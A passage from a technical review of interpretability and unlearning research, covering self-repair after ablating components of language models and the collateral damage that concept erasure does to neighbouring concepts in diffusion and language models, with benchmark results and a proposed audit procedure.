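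The model lost 2.52 points of direct effect, but the margin fell by only 0.28, so the rest of the model made up for about 89% of the loss. The eight backup heads supplied less than half of this compensation. Their contribution rose by 1.11, while the other heads' contribution rose by 1.16, mostly because those other heads stopped lowering the margin. Two of them normally reduce the score of whatever name the model is already about to predict. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair in this task to these two heads.

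In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath and colleagues at Google DeepMind found a similar response in Chinchilla 7B, a model about sixty times larger. They used 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, and replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with its output on other prompts. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 caused layer 20 to contribute more. Late feed-forward blocks, which often lower the score of the leading word, also lowered it less. When the ablated layer was in the middle of the model, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Wang's team had suspected that dropout teaches a model to keep backups, but Chinchilla 7B showed this response even though DeepMind had trained it without dropout.

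Rushing and Nanda then tested single heads on ordinary text in several families of models. For each head, they looked at the 2% of words where its direct effect was largest. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was partial and varied widely from word to word. On some words, ablating a head raised the logit of the correct word.

Rushing and Nanda identified two causes of self-repair. One is a rescaling step called layer normalisation. The other is anti-erasure, in which ablating a head also stops later neurons from cancelling part of its effect. For example, if a head adds 1 point to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, ablating the head lowers the logit by only 0.3. A few neurons did much of this, but different neurons did it for different words. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked among the ten strongest repairers on more than 16% of the words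 tested. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single clear explanation.

### Finding backups by removing the main heads first

A backup that contributes little in the intact model is hard to find by ablating one head at a time. Gong and colleagues therefore ablate each candidate head twice, once in the intact model and once in a model that already lacks the main heads. The score of head $u$ is the growth in its effect:

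$$\text{score}(u)=\mathcal{E}(u\mid\text{main heads removed})-\mathcal{E}(u\mid\text{intact}),$$

where $\mathcal{E}$ is the size of the change in the model's predictions over its whole vocabulary. A head whose effect grows from 0.02 to 0.10 scores 0.08. A head with an effect of 0.50 both times scores zero, however important it is.

They judged each ranking by its AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen other head. A random order scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. Ranking the 141 candidates by the effect of ablating each one alone in the intact model gave 0.60. Ranking them by the same effect after removing the name movers gave 0.76, and ranking them by the growth in effect, the second measurement minus the first, gave 0.94. Both the removal and the subtraction are therefore necessary, since a head that matters in the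 damaged model may also have mattered before the removal.

To test whether any similar damage would expose the same heads, the researchers searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in damage and depth. Removing those sets first gave an average AUC of only 0.40. In another test, they removed the name movers and held the eight backups at their normal outputs so that the backups could not respond. The margin fell by a further 0.57 points.

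Despite the AUC of 0.94, only four of the eight highest-scoring heads were known backups. A much simpler method, ranking heads by how closely their activity followed that of the name movers, gave an AUC of 0.93 without any removal. The backups can therefore be detected in the intact model, but ablating them one at a time is a poor way to find them. The evidence is weaker outside this well-studied task. Growth agreed with measured repair in eleven of twelve tests on four kinds of head in GPT-2, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

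The method suits concept erasure because the developer already knows which components are removed. Scoring all 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B took six minutes on one graphics processor. Pochinkov and Schoots used a similar idea when they recalculated their neuron scores after each round of pruning.

### Counterweights and the dose law

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the "backup" response was there all along, rather than switching on when the main component fails. An ordinary ablation cannot distinguish the two, because it compares the model only with and without the component, and two points fit a straight line as well as they fit a switch, so they varied the removed signal by degrees.

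The researchers had versions of Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral, with seven to nine billion parameters, judge statements true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed in one detail, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" and "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome". In each model the researchers identified one or two neurons, the core, that accounted for much of the verdict. Setting the core to its value from the partner statement cut the margin between the right and wrong answers by 53% to 57%.

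They express any value $v$ imposed on a core neuron as a dose,

$$\lambda=\frac{v-m}{(a-a')/2},$$

where $a$ is the neuron's normal activation on the statement, $a'$ its activation on the partner, and $m$ the midpoint between them. A dose of 1 leaves the neuron as it was. A dose of 0 removes the difference between true and false, and a dose of −1 gives the neuron the value for the opposite statement.

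At each dose they measured how much a later component contributed to the right answer, by replacing its activation with the one it has on the partner statement and recording how far the margin fell. The contributions closely followed a straight line:

$$E(\lambda)=\text{own}+\gamma\lambda .$$

Here "own" is the component's contribution at dose 0, and $\gamma$ is the strength of its coupling to the core. Ahmad and colleagues call the component a relay if $\gamma$ is positive, meaning it passes on the core's signal, and a counterweight if $\gamma$ is negative, meaning it works against the core.

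One neuron's own contribution in the last layer of Mistral is −0.39 and its coupling is −0.40, so it lowers the margin by 0.79 in the intact model. At dose 0 it lowers the margin by 0.39, and at dose −1 its contribution is almost exactly zero. The neuron's response to the core is the same at every dose, and its contribution rises by 0.8 between the intact model and dose −1 because the signal it was opposing is lost. Someone who saw only those two models might conclude that the neuron was compensating for the removal.

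The same line can describe a backup head that adds to the right answer. A head with an own contribution of 0.21 and a coupling of −0.14 would add 0.07 in the intact model and 0.21 at dose 0. Head B in the earlier calculation is a counterweight in this sense, because head A held B's output down by half a unit.

Of the 81 later components that the core could influence, 68 had a coupling reliably different from zero. These were 52 counterweights and 16 relays. That ratio is not a general rate, because the researchers had chosen components whose outputs promote or suppress words for truth and falsehood. They fitted the lines at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then tested them at ½ and −½. Depending on the model, the lines explained 65% to 91% of the variation at the new doses (measured by R²).

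The measured responses began with the first reduction in the core's signal. A reserve would have stayed flat until the signal had fallen past some point and then risen, so this is good evidence against an abrupt switch in these components. It doesn't establish an exact straight line, because the new doses lay between the old ones and a slightly curved line predicted the responses at those doses better than a straight one. Beyond a dose of −1, the responses levelled off.

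One of Gong and colleagues' experiments supports the idea of a standing coupling, although they describe their backup heads as dormant. They turned the name movers down a quarter at a time and measured at each level how much ablating a backup head reduced the margin. The average reduction rose in almost equal steps, from 0.047 in the intact model to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104, with no sign of a threshold.

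Ahmad and colleagues also tested the law on the name task in GPT-2 Small, where other researchers had already labelled the heads. They varied two of the three name movers. Seven of the ten heads that these two could influence followed the line, all of them as counterweights. The strongest by far was one of the two heads that suppress the predicted name. But the head that Gong and colleagues present as their clearest example of a backup showed no reliable coupling. The two experiments removed different heads and measured different effects, so their results do not directly contradict each other. Some heads may still be true reserves, which Ahmad and colleagues say they cannot rule out.

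The weights partly indicate how strong a coupling is. Each later component has weights that determine which directions in the residual stream it responds to. The measured coupling tended to be stronger when these directions more closely matched the vector that a core neuron adds, with a rank correlation of 0.73 across the 81 components. The match does not indicate whether a component is a relay or a counterweight. It also correlated about as well with a component's ordinary contribution to the verdict as with the coupling, so it may reflect general importance to the task.

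All of this evidence comes from true-or-false verdicts at a single word in four models, plus one small test on names. Nobody has yet tested the law on longer generated text, such as a paragraph about horses. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that counterweights might also explain partial recovery after unlearning, but they present no evidence for this.

### The choice of ablation value

The dose formula also shows why different kinds of ablation can disagree. Suppose a core neuron has an activation of 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner:

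| Value imposed | Dose on the true statement | Dose on the false statement |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | −2 | 2 |
| The average, 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Taken from another true statement, 6 | 1 | −1 |
| Taken from another false statement, 2 | −1 | 1 |

Setting this neuron to zero moves its signal beyond "false" on both statements instead of removing it, so on the false one the neuron now pushes toward the right answer twice as strongly as before. Using the average works well here, but the result is less reliable when a neuron's two activations are close together, because the formula then divides by a small number. In the data of Ahmad and colleagues, ablating with the average produced doses as large as 5.1. Values taken from other inputs can leave the signal unchanged or reverse it, depending on the input, which may explain some of the noise that Rushing and Nanda saw.

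The replacement value also affects how well ablation finds backup heads. In GPT-2, single ablations ranked the backup heads with an AUC of 0.60 when Gong and colleagues used zero and 0.75 when they used the average. The growth score changed much less, from 0.94 to 0.97. Averages are therefore usually better for judging what a component does. But a developer who plans to release a model with some weights set to zero should measure the damage at zero, because users will get that model.

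### How much comes from normalisation

The simple sum for the logits leaves out layer normalisation, which divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its overall size before the model converts it into logits. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything left in the stream contributes more to the logits. Suppose "horse" has a logit of 15, of which the ablated head supplied 0.5. If the remaining contributions grow by 2%, the new logit is 14.5 × 1.02, or 14.79. The logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, even though no other component has taken over the head's function. The same 2% increase applies to the remaining contributions for "donkey" and every other word.

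Rushing and Nanda estimated that normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but warned that the figure was rough. Ahmad and colleagues found that normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the change in the counterweights they audited. At large doses, several of these counterweights went from a negative contribution to a positive one, which they argued rescaling cannot cause.

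These results conflict less than they seem to. The 4.5% limit comes from three neurons in three models, and the researchers swapped the core's activation for another value instead of deleting it. A swap does not necessarily shrink the stream, and Ahmad and colleagues say that their limit does not extend to deletion. Gong and colleagues deleted heads, then repeated the test with the normalisation held at its original values. The backup heads kept 81% of their growth, so normalisation accounted for about a fifth of the growth on that task. Normalisation therefore contributes to self-repair after a deletion, but the backup heads in GPT-2 do not depend on it.

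### Why single removals mislead

In the name task, ablating the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. Ranking components by single ablations would have underestimated the importance of both groups, because the backups compensated when the name movers were removed and contributed little when the name movers were intact.

Adding up the damage from single removals can also overestimate the damage from removing the same components together. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) distinguishes components that work in parallel from those that work in series. If either of two heads can supply "horse", removing one does little and removing both does a lot. If two heads form a chain, removing either one breaks it, and removing the second adds nothing. *Accordion* (2026) found the second pattern in a language model that runs some of its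 layers twice. When the second runs of layers 7, 8 and 9 were removed one at a time, the increases in the model's prediction error summed to 0.02465, but removing all three together raised it by only 0.00807. For layers spaced further apart, the sum and the joint effect were nearly equal.

In Geneformer, a model trained on gene activity in single cells, removing components together also had less effect than the sum of removing each alone. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) reports that the ratio of the joint effect to this sum was 0.74 for pairs of internal features and 0.59 for triples. The paper interprets this as redundancy, although components that can replace one another would normally give a ratio above 1. Some functions have no obvious backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the connections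 that four models use to tell living things from objects, then repeated the search on what was left. It found no compact replacement, though the search could have missed a more diffuse one.

Only a joint removal can tell these cases apart. A developer can avoid testing every group by removing the components chosen for "horse", looking for others whose effect has grown, and testing the two sets together. A component whose effect has grown may hold a second copy of the concept, but it may instead be a counterweight that also serves other concepts, and removing it too could then add to the off-target damage. Gong and colleagues checked for such damage on unrelated text by removing the name movers together with either the eight heads that their method selected or eight random heads. Removing the selected heads changed the model's predictions less, by 0.14 compared with 0.24 on a standard measure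 of the difference between two sets of probabilities. They did not test closely related abilities, where damage is more likely.

### Image models

No published study appears to have measured self-repair in a diffusion model, so nobody knows how much other components offset the damage from erasing "horse" in Stable Diffusion. The nearest evidence comes from a network that analyses images rather than generating them. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) removed blocks of that network singly, in pairs and in groups, and compared the results with those of random disturbances of the same size. The network's compensation depended on what the removed block had computed, not just on the size of the disturbance.

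The amounts measured in language models may not carry over to diffusion models, where a component could respond to the missing signal within one denoising step and again at every later step, when the partly denoised image has also changed. These repeated responses could restore more of an erased concept, such as a horse, than a single pass would, or spread the damage to the rest of the image. Researchers could test this by starting the intact and ablated models from the same random noise and holding the ablated model's later components at their outputs from the intact model, first within one step and then across all steps.

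## Audits of damage in models after erasure

Self-repair can undo some of the damage from an erasure, and downstream breakage can add to it. Users see only the net result, which is that the model draws or writes some things worse than before. Researchers identify these losses by comparing the model's output before and after the erasure. The usual tests rely mostly on content that has little to do with the target. Several newer audits also test neighbour concepts and reveal losses that the usual tests miss.

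### What the usual checks measure

A common check for image models is to measure accuracy on a few classes other than the erased one. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha and colleagues, 2025) traces this practice to the 2023 paper on Erased Stable Diffusion, which used ten object classes. ConceptPrune's main test had the same form. Some tests cover even less. The cartoon test in *Erasing Without Collateral Damage*, for example, used only Pikachu, dogs and legislators as concepts outside the target group.

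Two other checks, the CLIP score and FID, usually run on captions from COCO, a large collection of photographs of everyday scenes. CLIP is a model that turns pictures and texts into vectors of the same kind. The CLIP score is the cosine similarity between a picture's vector and its caption's vector, usually multiplied by 100. For FID, an image-recognition network turns each picture into a list of features, and the formula compares the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of the features in the two sets of pictures:

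$$\text{FID}=\lVert\mu_1-\mu_2\rVert^2+\text{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right).$$

Some papers compare each model's pictures with real photographs. Others, such as *Efficient Utility-Preserving Machine Unlearning with Implicit Gradient Surgery* (2025), compare the edited model's pictures with the original model's.

Average CLIP score and FID can both hide damage to concepts close to the target. Suppose that 100 of 30,000 captions ask for a donkey and that erasing "horse" ruins all 100 pictures. If the CLIP score of those pictures falls by 12 points, the average over all captions falls by only 0.04. If their features all shift by a distance $D$ in the same direction, the mean of the whole set shifts by $D/300$, which adds at most $D^2/90{,}000$ to the first term of an FID measured against the original model's pictures.

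FID can change very little when a concept is erased. *Concept Unlearning via Cross-Attention Activation Projection for Diffusion Models* (2026) reports an FID of 13.20 for the original Stable Diffusion on 30,000 COCO captions. Erasing Van Gogh's style raised it to 13.54 with Unified Concept Editing and to 14.24 with Receler, which adds small trained layers that block the target. With MACE, which combines a formula with fine-tuning, FID improved slightly to 13.02. FID does detect severe damage, as it rose to 22.15 when MACE erased nudity.

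Some recent papers therefore add separate tests for neighbouring concepts. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) acknowledges that the CLIP score on COCO mainly reflects overall usability, and also tests related concepts, such as "camera" after the erasure of "gun". *TILDE* (2026) reports one score for related concepts and another for unrelated ones. *Co-occurring Associated REtained concepts in Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) tests harmless things that tend to appear in the same pictures as the target. *Forget-It-All* (2026), whose method masks neurons and so is close to the removals discussed here, still relies on FID and CLIP score on COCO to check picture quality. In its test on five artists, the original and edited models generated pairs of pictures from the same random seed, but the paper uses these pairs only to score forgetting.

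### The SEE benchmark

Saha and colleagues built Side Effect Evaluation (SEE) from 79 everyday objects. Each prompt names an object and can add a size, a colour and a material, as in "small red wooden car". Each attribute has three possible values or can be left out, which gives 4³ = 64 prompts per object and 5,056 in all. After "car" is erased, the model should fail on the 64 car prompts and still draw the objects in the other 4,992.

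The researchers applied six erasure methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4 and generated four pictures per prompt, using the same random seeds for the original and edited models. CLIP then served as a classifier, and three models that answer questions about pictures checked whether the object was there. All four gave similar results. These are the CLIP figures:

| Method | Accuracy on the target and its variants | Accuracy on kept concepts | Kept points lost per target point removed |
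|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 92.7% | 92.2% | – |
| Unified Concept Editing | 30.0% | 66.9% | 0.40 |
| RECE | 23.1% | 57.6% | 0.50 |
| AdvUnlearn | 24.7% | 54.9% | 0.55 |
| MACE | 28.7% | 55.5% | 0.57 |
| Erased Stable Diffusion | 32.8% | 53.9% | 0.64 |
| SPM | 34.4% | 53.3% | 0.67 |

The last column, which is not in the paper, is the points lost on kept concepts divided by the points removed from the target. The ratio is 0.40 (25.3/62.7) for Unified Concept Editing and 0.67 (38.9/58.3) for SPM, which removed less of the target and did more damage to kept concepts.

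The ratio makes methods easy to compare, but a low value does not guarantee a useful erasure. A method that removed 10 points of the target and lost 3 points on kept concepts would score 0.30, better than all six methods, but would still draw the target in about 83 of 100 pictures. The damage from an extra point of erasure can also differ from the average damage per point. RECE removed 6.9 points more than Unified Concept Editing and lost 9.2 points more on kept concepts. A developer who chose RECE over Unified Concept Editing would therefore lose 1.3 points on kept concepts for each extra point of erasure, rather than the average of 0.50.

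An average over 78 kept objects also doesn't show which objects lost the most accuracy. Saha and colleagues found that losses were worst for the concepts most similar to the target. When Unified Concept Editing erased "cup", accuracy on cups fell from 92.4% to 9.9%, and accuracy on wine glasses fell from 91.2% to 47.4%. The ratio of the wine glass loss to the cup loss is 0.53. For SPM it is 0.60, so most of the gap between the best and worst methods disappears for this pair.

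Tests that check only whether an object is present can also miss damage. After "couch" was erased, the models were given prompts such as "an image of a blue couch and a potted plant". The original model had given the attribute to the wrong object in 35.0% of pictures, and erasure raised this to between 52.1% (Unified Concept Editing) and 61.1% (SPM). In one case, after "bench" was erased, a prompt for a wooden bench and a bird produced a wooden bird, which a simple test for birds would count as a success.

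Scores after an erasure mean little without the original model's scores. Unified Concept Editing reduced accuracy from 37.3% to 9.5% on forks and from 97.4% to 34.7% on teddy bears, a drop of 28 percentage points for forks and 63 for teddy bears. Saha and colleagues nevertheless list forks among the easiest objects to erase and teddy bears among the hardest, because accuracy after the erasure was lower for forks.

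### EraseBench

Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing More Than Intended?*, approached the same problem by choosing the neighbours deliberately. Their benchmark, EraseBench, has more than 100 concepts and four kinds of relatedness: objects that look alike (cat and tiger), artists with similar styles (Van Gogh and Cézanne), members of the same category (goldfish and guppy), and things that people name in pairs (sun and moon). They applied five methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4, with at least ten prompts per concept and ten pictures per prompt. CLIP recognised the neighbours this often:

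| Method | Similar objects | Similar artists | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 85.0% | 69.0% | 88.5% |
| Unified Concept Editing | 82.7% | 61.0% | 86.1% |
| MACE | 66.4% | 49.2% | 70.7% |
| Erased Stable Diffusion | 65.9% | 40.3% | 70.6% |
| Receler | 65.4% | 22.8% | 57.5% |
| AdvUnlearn | 64.3% | 27.4% | 64.6% |

Within categories, recognition fell from 92.1% to 66.9% with MACE, 60.1% with AdvUnlearn and 36.7% with Receler. The relative drop was largest for artists. Receler cut recognition of similar artists by two-thirds, but using it to erase Van Gogh raised FID on everyday scenes by only about one point.

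Even an average over neighbours can hide a large loss. Unified Concept Editing appears to do almost no damage in the table, but when it erased "goat", recognition of sheep fell from 99% to 37%, while recognition of bighorn sheep fell only from 99% to 96%. The classifier also makes errors. It found a seal in 53% of the original model's seal pictures and in 74% after Unified Concept Editing was used to erase seals. The benchmark's neighbours for "horse" are mule, donkey, llama and tapir, but the paper does not report individual scores for erasing "horse".

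Amara and colleagues also measured the quality of the neighbours that the models could still draw. They used a model trained on people's ratings to score the pictures for visible flaws, with higher scores meaning fewer flaws. Erasing "cat" lowered the score for related animals from 87.7 to between 72.4 and 74.6, depending on the method, and Unified Concept Editing did worst. Eleven people then compared 50 pairs of pictures from the original model and from models edited with Unified Concept Editing. They tended to prefer the originals for quality and lack of distortion, but were closer to neutral on which picture matched the text better. CLIP might miss such distortions, for example by still classifying a five-legged donkey as a donkey.

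Explicitly protecting neighbouring concepts helped only partly. Adding concepts such as tiger and panther to the set that the erasure of "cat" should preserve improved the images of those animals, but some distortions remained. Adding unrelated concepts such as house and boat did not prevent the flaws. The cat itself also reappeared more as the number of protected related animals increased. CARE shows the same trade-off between sparing a neighbour and erasing a target that overlaps with it.

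### Where the two benchmarks agree

SEE and EraseBench both find that erasure damages neighbouring concepts and that Unified Concept Editing does the least damage relative to how much it erases. They also rank the methods they share in nearly the same order. The damage ratio for Unified Concept Editing is 0.05 on similar objects in EraseBench and 0.40 in SEE. The corresponding ratios are 0.26 and 0.57 for MACE, 0.27 and 0.55 for AdvUnlearn, and 0.31 and 0.64 for Erased Stable Diffusion.

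The losses in EraseBench are much smaller than those in SEE. They should be larger, because EraseBench tests only close neighbours in this comparison, while SEE averages over 78 mostly unrelated objects. EraseBench also found no loss on distant concepts. After "cat", "goat" or "seal" was erased, CLIP recognised every house and every hot air balloon with every method tested. In SEE, the average loss across all the kept objects was 25 to 39 points, so many distant objects must have been affected.

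SEE's prompts may be easier to disrupt because they combine size, colour and material, while houses and balloons may be too easy to generate for damage to show, since the original model also scored 100% on them. The classifiers may also have chosen from different lists of labels. Neither paper tests these explanations. A developer can therefore use such benchmarks to choose between methods with some confidence, but not to predict how many points the score for "donkey" will drop.

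*EMMA* (2025), a benchmark of five erasure methods, also found that erasure often harms visually related concepts. It further reports that erasure can strengthen a model's gender and ethnic biases, a risk that neither accuracy nor FID would reveal.

### From edited weights to removed components

The methods in SEE and EraseBench all change or add weights instead of deleting components. Unified Concept Editing and RECE recalculate weights with a formula, Erased Stable Diffusion and AdvUnlearn fine-tune the model, and SPM and Receler train small additions to it. Deleting components probably causes a similar pattern of damage, because the pattern depends partly on what concepts share in the original model. If the same neurons help to draw cups and wine glasses, switching them off will affect both. The loss of related dog breeds under ConceptPrune and the difficulty of separating Python from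 other programming languages fit this pattern.

The amount of damage measured for other erasure methods does not carry over to the removal of components. Methods that change the same model in different ways differ by a factor of nine in their loss on similar objects. Removal leaves the remaining weights unchanged, which could limit the damage, but it has no training step that could compensate for harm to neighbouring concepts. Careful selection of components does not guarantee a precise removal either. *LACUNA* (2026) notes that researchers have no ground truth about which parameters hold a given piece of knowledge, and cites a finding that the success of unlearning does not depend on targeting the parameters that localisation methods pick out. To provide that ground truth, it uses a test model in which researchers fix where the knowledge will be stored before training it on the data. Running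 SEE or EraseBench on models with deleted components would show more directly how much damage removal causes.

### Knowledge holes in language models

Developers of language models usually rely on general tests such as MMLU to check for damage after unlearning, which updates a model's weights so that it loses chosen knowledge. Ko, Just and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, looked for harmless questions that the original model answers well and the unlearned model answers badly. They counted such a question as a knowledge hole only if its answer did not come from the forgotten text.

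They tested four unlearning methods. Three of these removed harmful answers on subjects such as drugs and weapons from the language model Mistral-7B. The fourth, RMU, removed hazardous biology from Zephyr-7B. For questions close to the target, a language model took keywords from the forgotten text and wrote harmless questions around them. If the text explained how to mix two substances into a bomb, for example, a question might be about mixing ingredients in cooking. Another language model graded the answers from 1 to 10:

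| Method | Questions close to the target | Share of those answers graded 1 afterwards | MT-Bench (general, free-form) | MMLU (general, multiple-choice) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMU | 7.26 → 3.45 | 38.5% | 6.70 → 5.08 | 53.5% → 51.2% |
| GAKL | 7.26 → 2.26 | 75.2% | 6.70 → 5.49 | 53.5% → 51.6% |
| NPOGD | 7.26 → 3.66 | 31.7% | 6.70 → 6.04 | 53.5% → 53.6% |
| RMU | 7.85 → 4.50 | 45.7% | 7.26 → 6.96 | 58.5% → 57.4% |

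A grade of 1 usually meant an incomplete or meaningless answer. After RMU, the model could not coherently explain how virology relates to medicine and biochemistry, even though its MMLU score had fallen by only about one point.

Some of this contrast comes from the test format, because a model that can no longer write a sensible paragraph may still pick the right letter from four options. Scores on MT-Bench, which asks for free-form answers on general subjects, fell by 4% to 24%, while grades on the questions close to the target fell by 43% to 69%. Multiple-choice tests therefore understate the damage, but closeness to the target also matters.

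Scores on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, were even more misleading, rising from 56.0% to 60.7% after LLMU. Ko and colleagues think the score rose because the unlearning procedure used TruthfulQA as the material to preserve. A test is no longer useful for checking damage once the developer has trained on it.

To search more widely, the researchers then trained a language model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for writing valid questions that the unlearned model answered badly. On the questions this search collected, 82.3% to 98.7% of the unlearned models' answers received a grade of 1. These figures do not show how common such failures are, because the researchers kept only the questions that produced the worst answers. The questions built from keywords did not depend on the unlearned model's answers, so their rate of 31.7% to 75.2% is a better guide to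 the damage near the target.

The holes were difficult to fill. Fine-tuning the LLMU model on the failed questions restored its answers to them, but after one version of this repair, 90% of its responses to the forbidden prompts were harmful again. After the other version, only 10% were harmful, but a new search still found many questions that the model could not answer. Ko and colleagues also added the failed questions to the material to preserve and repeated the unlearning. Over three rounds, the average grade near the target went from 3.45 to 6.15, then to 2.45, then to 4.66. *Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) extends the idea to models that also take pictures as input, where a hole may depend on a particular combination of picture and question.

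### Searching for unexpected side effects

Ko and colleagues search for questions on which the unlearned model does badly. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for any consistent difference between two models, good or bad. Both models answer the same prompts, which the researchers group by topic. For each group, a language model reads about twenty pairs of answers and describes a possible difference, for example that one model leaves more answers unfinished. Another language model then judges how well each of a set of new answers fits this description, without being told which model wrote it. A description passes only if these judgements separate the two models better than chance, after a correction for the number of descriptions tested.

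The researchers tested the procedure by comparing a model with a copy they had told to adopt a particular personality. Across 36 personalities, the procedure identified the right one in every run, even from prompts about other traits. These differences were large, so the result is weak evidence of how well the procedure finds subtle ones.

They then applied it to a version of Llama-2-7B that other researchers had fine-tuned to forget Harry Potter. No description passed on 135 groups of prompts about personality and values, and fewer than one in 15 passed on average on TruthfulQA. But about 10 of 50 passed on BOLD, a collection of text openings for the model to continue. Many of these openings are about named people and other entities. The unlearned model more often left blanks, assigned people to the wrong roles or gave vague answers, although the prompts had nothing to do with Harry Potter.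 The best AUC was 0.644, so the judge would correctly rank a pair of answers, one from each model, about 64% of the time. The damage was therefore mild in a typical answer but spread over many subjects.

The lack of findings on personality is weaker evidence. In all the tests on real models, no description with an AUC below about 0.57 passed, so the procedure could have missed smaller changes. It also examines typical answers and can miss rare failures, which Ko and colleagues' search is good at finding. The comparison also doesn't show whether forgetting Harry Potter caused the poor answers or whether any fine-tuning of that kind would have caused them.

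Pope and colleagues edited ten facts in Llama-3-8B, one of them about Tirana, the capital of Albania. The edited model then tended to drift into the politics of Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union, and described entertainers as political figures. A standard test that measured only the probabilities of "yes" and "no" showed almost no change. A list of concepts neighbouring Tirana would not have included entertainers, so checking those concepts would not have revealed that damage either.

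### A workable audit

A developer who plans to remove the components for "horse" should choose the neighbouring concepts to test before the removal, so that the results can't influence the choice. The list could start with mule, donkey, llama and tapir from EraseBench, and add things that often appear with horses, such as saddles and carts. Prompts such as "a white horse and a red barn" would show whether attributes leak. The developer should also set the largest acceptable loss for each entry in advance, and use none of the test prompts to tune the removal. The distant controls, such as "castle", should include some that the original model gets right only about 80% of the time, because damage may not show up on very easy prompts.

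The original and the damaged model generate pictures for each prompt from the same random seeds. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) defines damage as the average difference between the pictures that the two models generate from the same input. Sharing seeds makes the estimate of damage more precise. Suppose that the number of pictures that correctly show a donkey falls from 90 to 80 out of 100. The standard error of that fall is 5 percentage points if the seeds are unrelated. If the models share seeds, and 12 pictures lose their donkey while 2 gain one, the standard error is 3.6 points.

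Next, the developer removes random sets of components from fresh copies of the original and repeats the tests. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) offers a model for this control, with random sets that match the chosen components in number of parameters, although the method trains the components instead of removing them. For removing a direction, *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) compares the real direction with a random one. The random components should also match the horse components in activity. Several random sets are better than one, since a single draw might happen to include something important. The results might look like this (all figures are invented):

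| Prompt | Original model | Horse components removed | Random components removed (average) | Loss beyond random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | 95% | 5% | 93% | 88 points |
| Donkey | 90% | 60% | 86% | 26 points |
| Saddle | 80% | 50% | 78% | 28 points |
| Castle | 90% | 88% | 87% | −1 point |

When "horse" was erased, "donkey" lost 30 points, but any removal of the same size would have caused 4 points of that loss. The small loss on "castle" is not specific to erasing horses. The developer should report the result for each concept, along with the worst cases, because an average would mix the large loss on "donkey" with the small one on "castle". People should also inspect a sample of pictures for flaws that a classifier does not detect.

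The last step is to search for damage that is not on the list. For a language model, the developer can run both kinds of search, one for the worst failures and one for typical differences. For an image model, a program that describes pictures could propose differences between paired outputs, and a blinded judge could test them on new pairs. Any damage found needs a second test on fresh prompts, because a search that collects failures can't show how often they occur. Running the same searches on the models with random removals would show which side effects are specific to the concept. Pope and colleagues put the cost of proposing and testing one description at about nine cents, so the 200 descriptions in their Harry Potter audit would have cost about $18 per run.

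## Tests of whether the damage can be forecast before the removal

An audit finds damage only after a developer has erased the concept. A forecast would let the developer narrow the target, protect the concepts most at risk or leave the model unchanged. The evidence so far suggests that developers can predict fairly well which concepts are at risk, but much less well how badly those concepts will be damaged.

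### Which erasures harm which concepts

Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, erased concepts from Stable Diffusion one at a time and charted the effect of each erasure on 25 concepts. These came in five groups of related things, such as dogs, vehicles and musical instruments. The model drew 500 pictures of each concept before and after, and a picture counted as a success if the concept was among a classifier's top five guesses. The effect of erasing concept $e$ on concept $j$ is the fall in the success rate $G$:

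$$\Delta(e,j)=G_{\text{original}}(j)-G_{e\text{ erased}}(j).$$

Most of the damage was local. Erasing the English springer harmed the other four dog breeds and left nearly everything else unchanged. Erasing Taylor Swift, Van Gogh, guns or nudity had little effect on the 25 concepts. Ecologists found a similar pattern in the ecological communities where they measured many effects.

Bell cotes (small housings for church bells) and oboes were exceptions, because they were damaged no matter which concept was erased. The original model already drew them less reliably than the other concepts, with success rates of roughly 60–80% compared with nearly 100%. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, the vulnerable concepts were bell cotes and projectors, which the original model also drew poorly. Pictures that the classifier only just recognises probably fail after any small disturbance. If so, removing random components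 would harm these concepts too, and a developer can identify them in advance by testing the original model.

Erasing one concept could also harm a second concept more than erasing the second harmed the first. The distance between two concepts is the same in both directions, so distance alone cannot forecast this asymmetry.

The damage also depended on what the edited model produced in place of the target. Redirecting "English springer" to the closely related Clumber spaniel damaged other concepts less than redirecting it to an empty prompt or something unrelated. Redirecting it to a synonym did even less damage but did not erase the springer properly. A developer who deletes components cannot choose a replacement in this way.

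A simple calculation suggests why damage might stay local. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026) analyses gradient ascent in linear regression, where each example is a vector. Forgetting one example adds error on another roughly in proportion to the square of their overlap (inner product). Horse and donkey had an overlap of 0.8 in the earlier two-dimensional illustration, which squares to 0.64. An overlap of 0.1 squares to 0.01, so a concept with that overlap would suffer about 1/64 as much damage.

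### Measuring overlap before the erasure

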